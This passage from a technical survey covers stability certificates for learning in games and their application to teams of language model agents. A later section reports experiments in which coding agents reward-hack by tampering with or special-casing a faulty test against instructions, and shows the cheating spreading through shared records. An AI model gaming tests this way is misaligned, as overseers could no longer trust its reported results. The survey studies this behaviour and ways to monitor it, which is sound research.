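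Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't always remove the impossibility. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the chain recurrent states must be exactly the strategies from which no player can gain more than some $\varepsilon$, the loop remains for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09. The impossibility then holds for a set of games with positive volume. But this result depends on requiring all approximate equilibria to be recurrent, and convergence to some of them would be enough for most purposes. Neither version of the theorem applies to randomised rules.

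### Functions that exist but say too little

When an equilibrium really is asymptotically stable, a certificate does exist. Many proof rules have no converse, but this one does: converse Lyapunov theorems, of which José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil proved standard versions in 1949 and 1956, guarantee a smooth Lyapunov function under mild conditions on the dynamics. For exponential stability there is even a formula. With $\varphi(t,x)$ for the state at time $t$ after starting at $x$, and the equilibrium at 0, let

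$$V(x) = \int_0^\infty \|\varphi(t,x)\|^2\,dt.$$

As the state moves along its trajectory, less of the integral remains, so $\dot V = -\|x\|^2$. For $\dot x = -x$ the formula gives $V = \tfrac12x^2$. But evaluating the integral requires solving the equations of motion, which a certificate should make unnecessary. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that $V$ is a polynomial or a small network.

Charles Conley proved in 1978 that for any continuous dynamics on a closed and bounded set, stable or not, there is a continuous function $V$ that decreases along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent set and is constant on each connected piece of that set. Every such learning process therefore has a certificate of sorts, which proves that the learners approach the chain recurrent set but gives no information about what they do inside it.

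Conley's function sometimes gives no information. In the $xy$ game, small jumps can carry the state from one circular orbit to the next, so every disc around the origin is a single chain recurrent piece and Conley's function is constant on it. The function $x^2 + y^2$ is more informative because it has a different value on each circle.

Conley's function is more useful for the modified quartic pair of learners, which circle the origin forever at a distance between 0.17 and 0.25. For this pair, the function decreases everywhere except at the origin and on the recurrent motion within that ring. This proves that the learners end up in recurrent motion, but it doesn't determine how long a cycle takes or what they earn on average.

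In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018), Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggest treating chain recurrent sets as the outcome of a game, since learning approaches them. Milionis and colleagues warn that these sets are fragile. If we add a slight pull toward the origin to the $xy$ game, so that $\dot x = -y - \delta x$ and $\dot y = x - \delta y$, the chain recurrent set shrinks from the whole disc to one point, however small $\delta > 0$ is. Milionis and colleagues therefore prefer a coarser description that remains valid under small errors in the model.

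### A game that runs a computer program

So far the question has been which certificates exist. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, asked whether an algorithm can predict where learning goes. They proved that replicator dynamics can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. The construction transfers this fact to learning in four steps:

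1. Start from a known system of polynomial equations on a 17-dimensional sphere that simulates a universal Turing machine. Each input corresponds to a starting point and each output to a target region. The trajectory enters the region exactly when the machine halts with that output.
2. Extend the equations to the surrounding 18-dimensional space, with an added term that draws every trajectory except one resting at the centre toward the sphere.
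3. Shift the coordinates so that they all stay positive.
4. Rewrite the equations as replicator dynamics for a game with a single payoff matrix.

The last step works because the growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Suppose that $x$ grows at the rate $xy^2 - 1$ and $y$ at the rate $x$. The product $m = xy^2$ then grows at the rate $(m - 1) + 2x$. With $m$ as a variable in its own right, both growth rates are linear:

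$$\dot x = x(m - 1), \qquad \dot m = m(m - 1 + 2x).$$

The same trick turns any polynomial system on positive variables into one with linear growth rates, but it adds more variables. A further change of variables turns these into action probabilities, whose growth depends linearly on the other probabilities through the payoff matrix.

For the resulting game, no algorithm can always determine whether learning from a given starting strategy reaches a given target region. It follows that, for any certificate format with a sound verifier, some trajectories of this game avoid a target region forever but have no certificate that proves it. If every such trajectory had a certificate, one could run the Turing machine while trying all possible certificates. Eventually either the machine would halt or a certificate would pass, which would solve the halting problem.

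The proof uses a game with up to $\binom{76}{18} + 1$ actions, about $10^{17}$, though Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would be enough. Their theorem also assumes continuous time. For multiplicative weights, the usual discrete version of replicator dynamics, they could simulate only machines with a known limit on running time, and they left the general case open.

They also conclude that convergence to an equilibrium is undecidable in general, because it is a special case of reaching a set. That doesn't follow, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. The conclusion would need a proof in which the target sets are neighbourhoods of equilibria.

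Andrade and colleagues point out that particular games and learning rules may well be decidable. A sound verifier can work even on an undecidable class, because it is allowed to return "unknown".

### When finding the equilibrium is the hard part

Moving straight toward a chosen equilibrium succeeds in almost every game, but computing the equilibrium may take too long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so no algorithm does it in polynomial time unless P = PPAD. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that this computational hardness is the real barrier to learning equilibria, since the topological theorem applies only to degenerate games and the strictest notion of convergence.

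Their main result on certificates concerns learning rules that converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. If both a single step of such a rule and a Lyapunov function for it could be computed in polynomial time, one could find an equilibrium by following a continuous function downhill. Problems solvable this way form the class CLS, which lies inside PPAD. Since finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, the two classes would then be equal. Unless they are, no such rule with polynomial-time steps has a Lyapunov function that can be computed in polynomial time.

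Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a convergent rule whose steps can be computed quickly would imply P = PPAD, even if the rule has no Lyapunov function. The known hardness of finding equilibria doesn't settle this, because such a rule could take exponentially many steps to converge. They also show that a common style of proof is unlikely to work.

These limits apply to rules that must handle every game. They don't apply to two-player zero-sum games, whose equilibria linear programming finds in polynomial time, and they don't prevent anyone from certifying a particular game whose equilibrium they already know.

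### Asking for less than an exact equilibrium

Jordan's game shows how much becomes possible with a weaker goal. Add a pull toward even odds to each player's gradient update:

$$\dot x_i = p_i - 3\big(x_i - \tfrac12\big).$$

When all the $a_i$ are 1, the function $V = \tfrac12\sum_i (x_i - \tfrac12)^2$ satisfies $\dot V \le -4V$, so the players converge to the equilibrium from every starting point. The rule is uncoupled and has no memory, but it doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's result because it doesn't converge to the exact equilibrium in neighbouring games. With $a_3 = 1.1$, the players settle at about $(0.506, 0.492, 0.513)$ instead of the equilibrium at $(0.524, 0.5, 0.5)$. No player could gain more than 0.02 by switching from the point where they settle, and the squared distance to that point is again a Lyapunov function.

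The players can stay safe without knowing where they will settle. Suppose that safety requires every probability to stay in the box between 0.3 and 0.7, and that each $a_i$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Then $p_i = a_i - (1 + a_i)x_{i+1}$ lies between $-0.43$ and 0.47 for all permitted values. At $x_i = 0.7$ the pull contributes $-0.6$, so the update is at most $-0.13$. At $x_i = 0.3$ it contributes $+0.6$, so the update is at least 0.17. The box is therefore a trapping region for every game in the family, and any step size up to $\tfrac13$ keeps the players inside it.

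## Applying certificates to groups of language model agents

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, chooses an action such as running code or sending a message, and reads the result before choosing again. Agents in a team build on one another's work. A certificate for the team would need a state of manageable size, a model of how that state changes, a formal definition of the states to avoid and, if the agents learn, the rule by which they adapt. All four are hard to get for language model agents, although engineers could write most of them down for trucks and drones.

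### Four missing ingredients

Many of these agents never change their weights while they work. They adapt through their context (the text the model reads before each reply), notes they save and messages from other agents. In the two coupled equations, $\theta$ is constant and all the learning happens in $x$, which now includes every agent's context and every shared file. Showing that the weights stay in a trapping region would therefore be trivial and would prove nothing about the agents' behaviour.

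This state has an enormous number of possible values. If a context holds 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, one agent has $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contexts.

A language model's weights determine how likely each reply is, but nobody can extract a usable equation of motion from them. Khan and Dey (2026), in *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, note that the update law of a group of language model agents is "never written down". A survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), avoids the problem for physical systems by treating the language model's error as an outside disturbance. If the rest of the system is input-to-state stable, a bounded error causes a bounded deviation. A physical limit such as a motor's top speed can bound the error, but no similar limit applies to the error in a false claim.

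Eslami and Yu give memory its own equation but set the term for ambiguous messages to zero. The conditions of their most general theorem can hold only if the parameters and goals are already zero. They require $V$ to be at least some multiple of the squared size of all the variables, including the parameters and goals, and also to decay toward zero while the parameters and goals stay fixed. Using only the physical state and memory in the bound would fix this, but the memory would still have to settle to a fixed value, and a useful memory keeps growing.

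The unsafe set is also harder to define for language model agents than for collisions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports experiments on cheating by coding agents, used a program to flag suspicious code and language models to check the flags without knowing the experimental condition. Only 78% of the flags were correct in the first experiment, but more than 99% were after the detector was revised. A proof that used the first detector to define the unsafe set would have been about a somewhat different property from cheating.

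### A joint certificate for self-adapting models

Nagaraj makes the most direct attempt at a certificate, for $K$ generative models that keep adapting inside one institution. The vector $W^k$ describes model $k$. It could hold the parameters of a small trainable add-on or a few summary statistics, and Nagaraj explicitly doesn't defend reading it as the model's full set of weights. The vectors follow

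$$dW^k = \Big[-\alpha W^k + \gamma\sum_{j} A_{kj}\,(\Phi - W^j)\Big]dt + \sigma\,dB^k.$$

The first term returns each model to a reference point at rate $\alpha$. In the second term, $\gamma$ is the coupling strength, $\Phi$ is a common target, and $A_{kj}$ is the share of model $k$'s coupling that comes from model $j$. These shares are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each model, and no model is coupled to itself. The last term is random noise of strength $\sigma$.

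The certificate is $V = \tfrac12\sum_k\|W^k\|^2$. Because of the noise, the models never come to rest, so stability here means that the average of $V$ settles at a finite level. Apart from noise and the constant target, a deviation along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\nu$ changes at rate $-(\alpha + \gamma\nu)$. The most negative eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(A)$, therefore causes trouble first, and the system is stable exactly when

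$$\gamma < \frac{\alpha}{|\lambda_{\min}(A)|}.$$

For two models, $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, which gives the condition stated at the start for two learners. Nagaraj analyses three networks of five models with $\alpha = 0.1$. In the complete network, every model affects every other. In the ring, each model affects its two neighbours. In the star, a hub affects four outer models and each of them affects the hub.

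| Network | $\lambda_{\min}(A)$ | Exact limit on $\gamma$ | Limit in simulation | Limit certified by $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.250 | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0.400 |
| Ring | −0.809 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Star | −1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

The star's certified limit is lower because $V$ weights every model equally, although the hub affects the outer models more than any one of them affects the hub. Nagaraj suggests using a weighted function to close the gap, and it is enough to weight the hub's term four times as heavily as each of the others. Without noise, this gives $\dot V \le -2(\alpha-\gamma)V$, which certifies every $\gamma$ below 0.100.

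The ranking of the networks also depends on their size. With six models, the ring's limit falls to 0.100, the same as the star's, while the complete network's rises to 0.500.

A firm may not want to reveal which of its models share data or training signals. Nagaraj therefore proposes a cryptographic proof that the secret matrix $A$ meets the certified limit. The proof doesn't involve the models' current state. If the coefficients are in the stable range, the decrease inequality holds in every state, and it holds with the most room when $W$ is huge, so checking it daily would reveal nothing. (A later part of the paper nevertheless recommends the daily check.)

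Nagaraj also simulated ten uncoupled models with the same small hidden drift. The joint alarm went off but none of the ten individual alarms did, because the individual alarms were set at twice the normal level and the joint alarm at 1.5 times. The drift raised the average individual value and the joint value by the same factor, 1.66. With individual alarms also set at 1.5 times, nine of the ten would have gone off. A sum over ten models is less noisy, which can justify a tighter joint alarm, but this simulation doesn't show that individual monitoring must miss the drift.

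Nagaraj acknowledges that the model assumes linear dynamics and the same $\alpha$ for every generative model, and that applying it to a real system would require estimating $\alpha$ locally. The simulations run the equation itself, so they check the algebra but provide no evidence about real generative models.

### A threshold that depends on a sign

Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull toward a weighted average of $\Phi$ and the other models' weights. The equation has the opposite effect where the other models are concerned. Since the shares add up to 1, the coupling term equals

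$$\gamma\Big(\Phi - \sum_j A_{kj}W^j\Big),$$

so if a model's neighbours move in one direction, the coupling pushes that model in the other. This could describe models that each try to correct the whole group's error, like the two controllers that each cancelled the full deviation and together overshot. It doesn't describe models that imitate one another.

A term that actually pulled each agent toward its neighbours would be $\gamma\sum_j A_{kj}(W^j - W^k)$. Deviations would then change at the rates $-\alpha - \gamma(1-\nu)$, where $\nu$ ranges over the eigenvalues of $A$. No eigenvalue has a real part above 1, so every deviation would decay at rate $\alpha$ or faster. The system would therefore be stable for every $\gamma$ on every network, with no threshold.

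The distance of the farthest model from the reference point certifies this. The average of that model's neighbours can't be farther from the reference point than the model itself, so the neighbours' pull never increases the largest distance, and self-decay shrinks it. Nagaraj's unweighted $V$ would certify the star only up to $\gamma = 0.4$. This limit would come from a weakness of the certificate, though it could be mistaken for a real threshold.

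Reversing only the sign of the neighbours' term in the original equation gives a third result. With $+\gamma\sum_j A_{kj}W^j$, the rates are $-\alpha+\gamma\nu$. The largest eigenvalue $\nu$ is 1 for every network, so the stability limit is always $\gamma = \alpha$. When $\gamma$ exceeds $\alpha$, all the models diverge together.

| Coupling between five models, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Complete | Ring | Star |
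|---|---|---|---|
| Push against the neighbours' average (Nagaraj's equation) | 0.400 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| Pull toward the neighbours' average | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Push in the direction of the neighbours' average | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Nagaraj concludes that replacing a central hub with a complete network quadruples the safe coupling, but this is true only in the first row. Finding out which row applies would require nudging one model and measuring how far and in which direction its neighbours move.

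If language models do move one another toward agreement, a certificate of convergence is easy to get but may be of little use. Khan and Dey use recorded debates to estimate how fast disagreement shrinks. If it is multiplied by $\lambda_2$ each round, it falls to 5% of its starting value within $\ln 20/(-\ln\lambda_2)$ rounds. In a simulated question-answering task, $\lambda_2$ was 0.881, so the deadline was 24 rounds. The majority's answer was stable from that round on in all 60 test debates, but that answer was correct in only 67% of them.

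Khan and Dey tested their method on a mathematical model of debate, in which agents average their beliefs and give more weight to those similar to their own. They haven't tested it on live language models. The deadline was late enough in 23 of the model's 24 settings. In a separate test where agents strongly favoured similar beliefs, the estimate was 0.983, which gives a deadline of 175 rounds, but no run had converged after 200. Khan and Dey recommend refusing to issue a deadline in such cases. Their "certificate" is therefore a statistical estimate, with no proof that covers every debate.

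### Cheating that spreads while the weights stay fixed

Vaid's experiments show how much a group can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. They concern reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

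Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't read it.

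When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also shows a working method. The effect of the label supports the first, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, from 17% to 58%.

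Testing an agent alone is like proving a property over a small box of states, because the test covers only contexts in which no teammate has cheated. Putting the agent in a group takes it outside that box. If $W^k$ in Nagaraj's equation stood for trainable parameters, $W^k$ would be constant for these agents, and $V$ would stay the same while cheating rose from 4% to 94%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted honest agents. The other 191 were live. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. On the first problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

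The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the live agents, so most of the first 11% must have cheated for some reason other than copying it. Failure may be one such reason, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

### Models of how errors spread

Several recent papers model the spread of a false claim among language model agents and derive a condition for it to die out. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapt a model of epidemics. If each agent has $k$ contacts, exposes each of them $\tau$ times on average before someone corrects it, and an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability $q$, then one spreader creates

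$$R = q\tau k$$

new ones. They prove that the state without the false claim is locally stable in their averaged equations if $R < 1$.

Fewer contacts reduce $R$, but agents also need contacts to catch their own mistakes. Suppose each agent is right 65% of the time and adopts the majority opinion among itself and its contacts. If errors are independent, it needs at least 16 contacts to reach 90% accuracy. With $\tau = 0.12$ and $q = \tfrac13$, any number from 16 to 24 achieves this while keeping $R$ below 1. With $q = \tfrac23$, $R$ is 1.28 at 16 contacts, so no number of contacts meets both requirements. Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, so the vote would help them less.

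The condition $R < 1$ doesn't rule out every outbreak. In simulations of 32 agents with $R = 0.64$, the claim still reached seven or more agents in 4.6% of runs. Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3, telling them how reliable each source was. The copies followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this tests whether the model follows instructions, not how readily it believes false claims.

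*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses a linear model, $H_{t+1} = P_tH_t + \epsilon_t$, where $H_t$ lists each agent's level of unsupported claims, $P_t$ describes how agents adopt them from one another, and $\epsilon_t$ adds new ones. If $P$ is constant and its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, old errors die out. If $P_t$ changes between rounds, a spectral radius below 1 for each matrix doesn't guarantee this. Similarly, a system that is stable under every fixed policy can become unstable while learning changes the policy.

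Parks and Alharthi (2026) found that new errors can matter more than old ones. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, updated a set of values over 12 steps in a chain, a star or a mesh. A measure based on the spectral radius predicted the smallest error for the chain and equal errors for the other two, but the chain's cumulative error was the largest, at 2,094, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. Each agent in the chain passed on its own small mistake, while the other arrangements combined several answers at every step. The test covered only one model and three arrangements, but it shows that a stability condition for old errors can be a poor guide to total error.

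A model that fits past data isn't necessarily reliable. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a spreading rate and a recovery rate to the average adoption curves of five-agent teams. Each curve has only four rounds after the starting value, so a model with two adjustable parameters can fit it fairly easily.

### An illustration: certifying a limit on cheating

Researchers can measure an agent's response instead of guessing it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small open model, mistral:7b, whether it would share a post that $m$ of its $k$ contacts had shared. They asked 200 times for each combination of post, $m$ and $k$. The measured probabilities closely predicted how posts spread through networks of 1,000 such agents, including the number of initial sharers needed for a large cascade. These agents had no memory, which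 made the prediction much easier.

Similar measurements could support a certificate for cheating. The following is only an illustration, because nobody has carried out the measurements it needs. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that an agent cheats if $m$ of its six neighbours cheated in the previous round, and suppose tests establish that

$$p(m) \le a + bm \quad\text{for } m = 0, \dots, 6.$$

The expected number of cheating neighbours is the sum of their individual probabilities, even if they influence one another. Agent $i$'s probability of cheating therefore satisfies

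$$P_i(t+1) \le a + b\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}P_j(t).$$

Let $V$ be the largest of these probabilities. Then $V(t+1) \le a + 6bV(t)$, so if $6b < 1$, $V$ eventually falls to $a/(1-6b)$ or approaches it. Like the certificate for string stability, this bound doesn't depend on the number of agents.

One of Vaid's experiments gives values for $p(1)$. When one of six teammates in the record had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 of 80 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 of 80 did. Without warnings, $p(1)$ is about 0.76, so $b$ can be below $\tfrac16$ only if $a$ is at least 0.59, which would make the certified limit useless.

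With two warnings, $a = 0.04$ and $b = 0.05$ would allow for the sampling error in 2 of 80. If further tests confirmed the same line for every other $m$, no agent's long-run probability of cheating would exceed 5.7%. This limits only the average, so large outbreaks could still happen. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least half the agents cheat in a given round could be as high as 11%.

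The tests would have to vary labels and warnings as well as $m$, because Vaid found that the two interact. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Seven values of $m$, three label conditions (accepted, rejected and none) and zero, one or two warnings make 63 situations. At 200 trials each, that is 12,600 trials for one model on one problem, which is feasible.

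Applying the result to other conditions is harder. On a second problem in Vaid's networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a rate measured on one problem is a poor guide to the rate on another. The number of neighbours matters too. Baumann and Starnini found that agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of their 100 contacts had.

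Agents' memory violates the assumption that only the last round matters. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents worked on two problems in the same conversation, and the record for the second was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The model would therefore need at least one more variable per agent to represent what that agent has already seen.

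A monitor could compare the actual rate of cheating with $a + bm$ while the agents work, and trigger a fail-safe if the rate was too high. The fail-safe could remove the cheat from the shared record, but Vaid leaves open whether that would stop the spread. Agents that had already read the cheat would still have it in their context.
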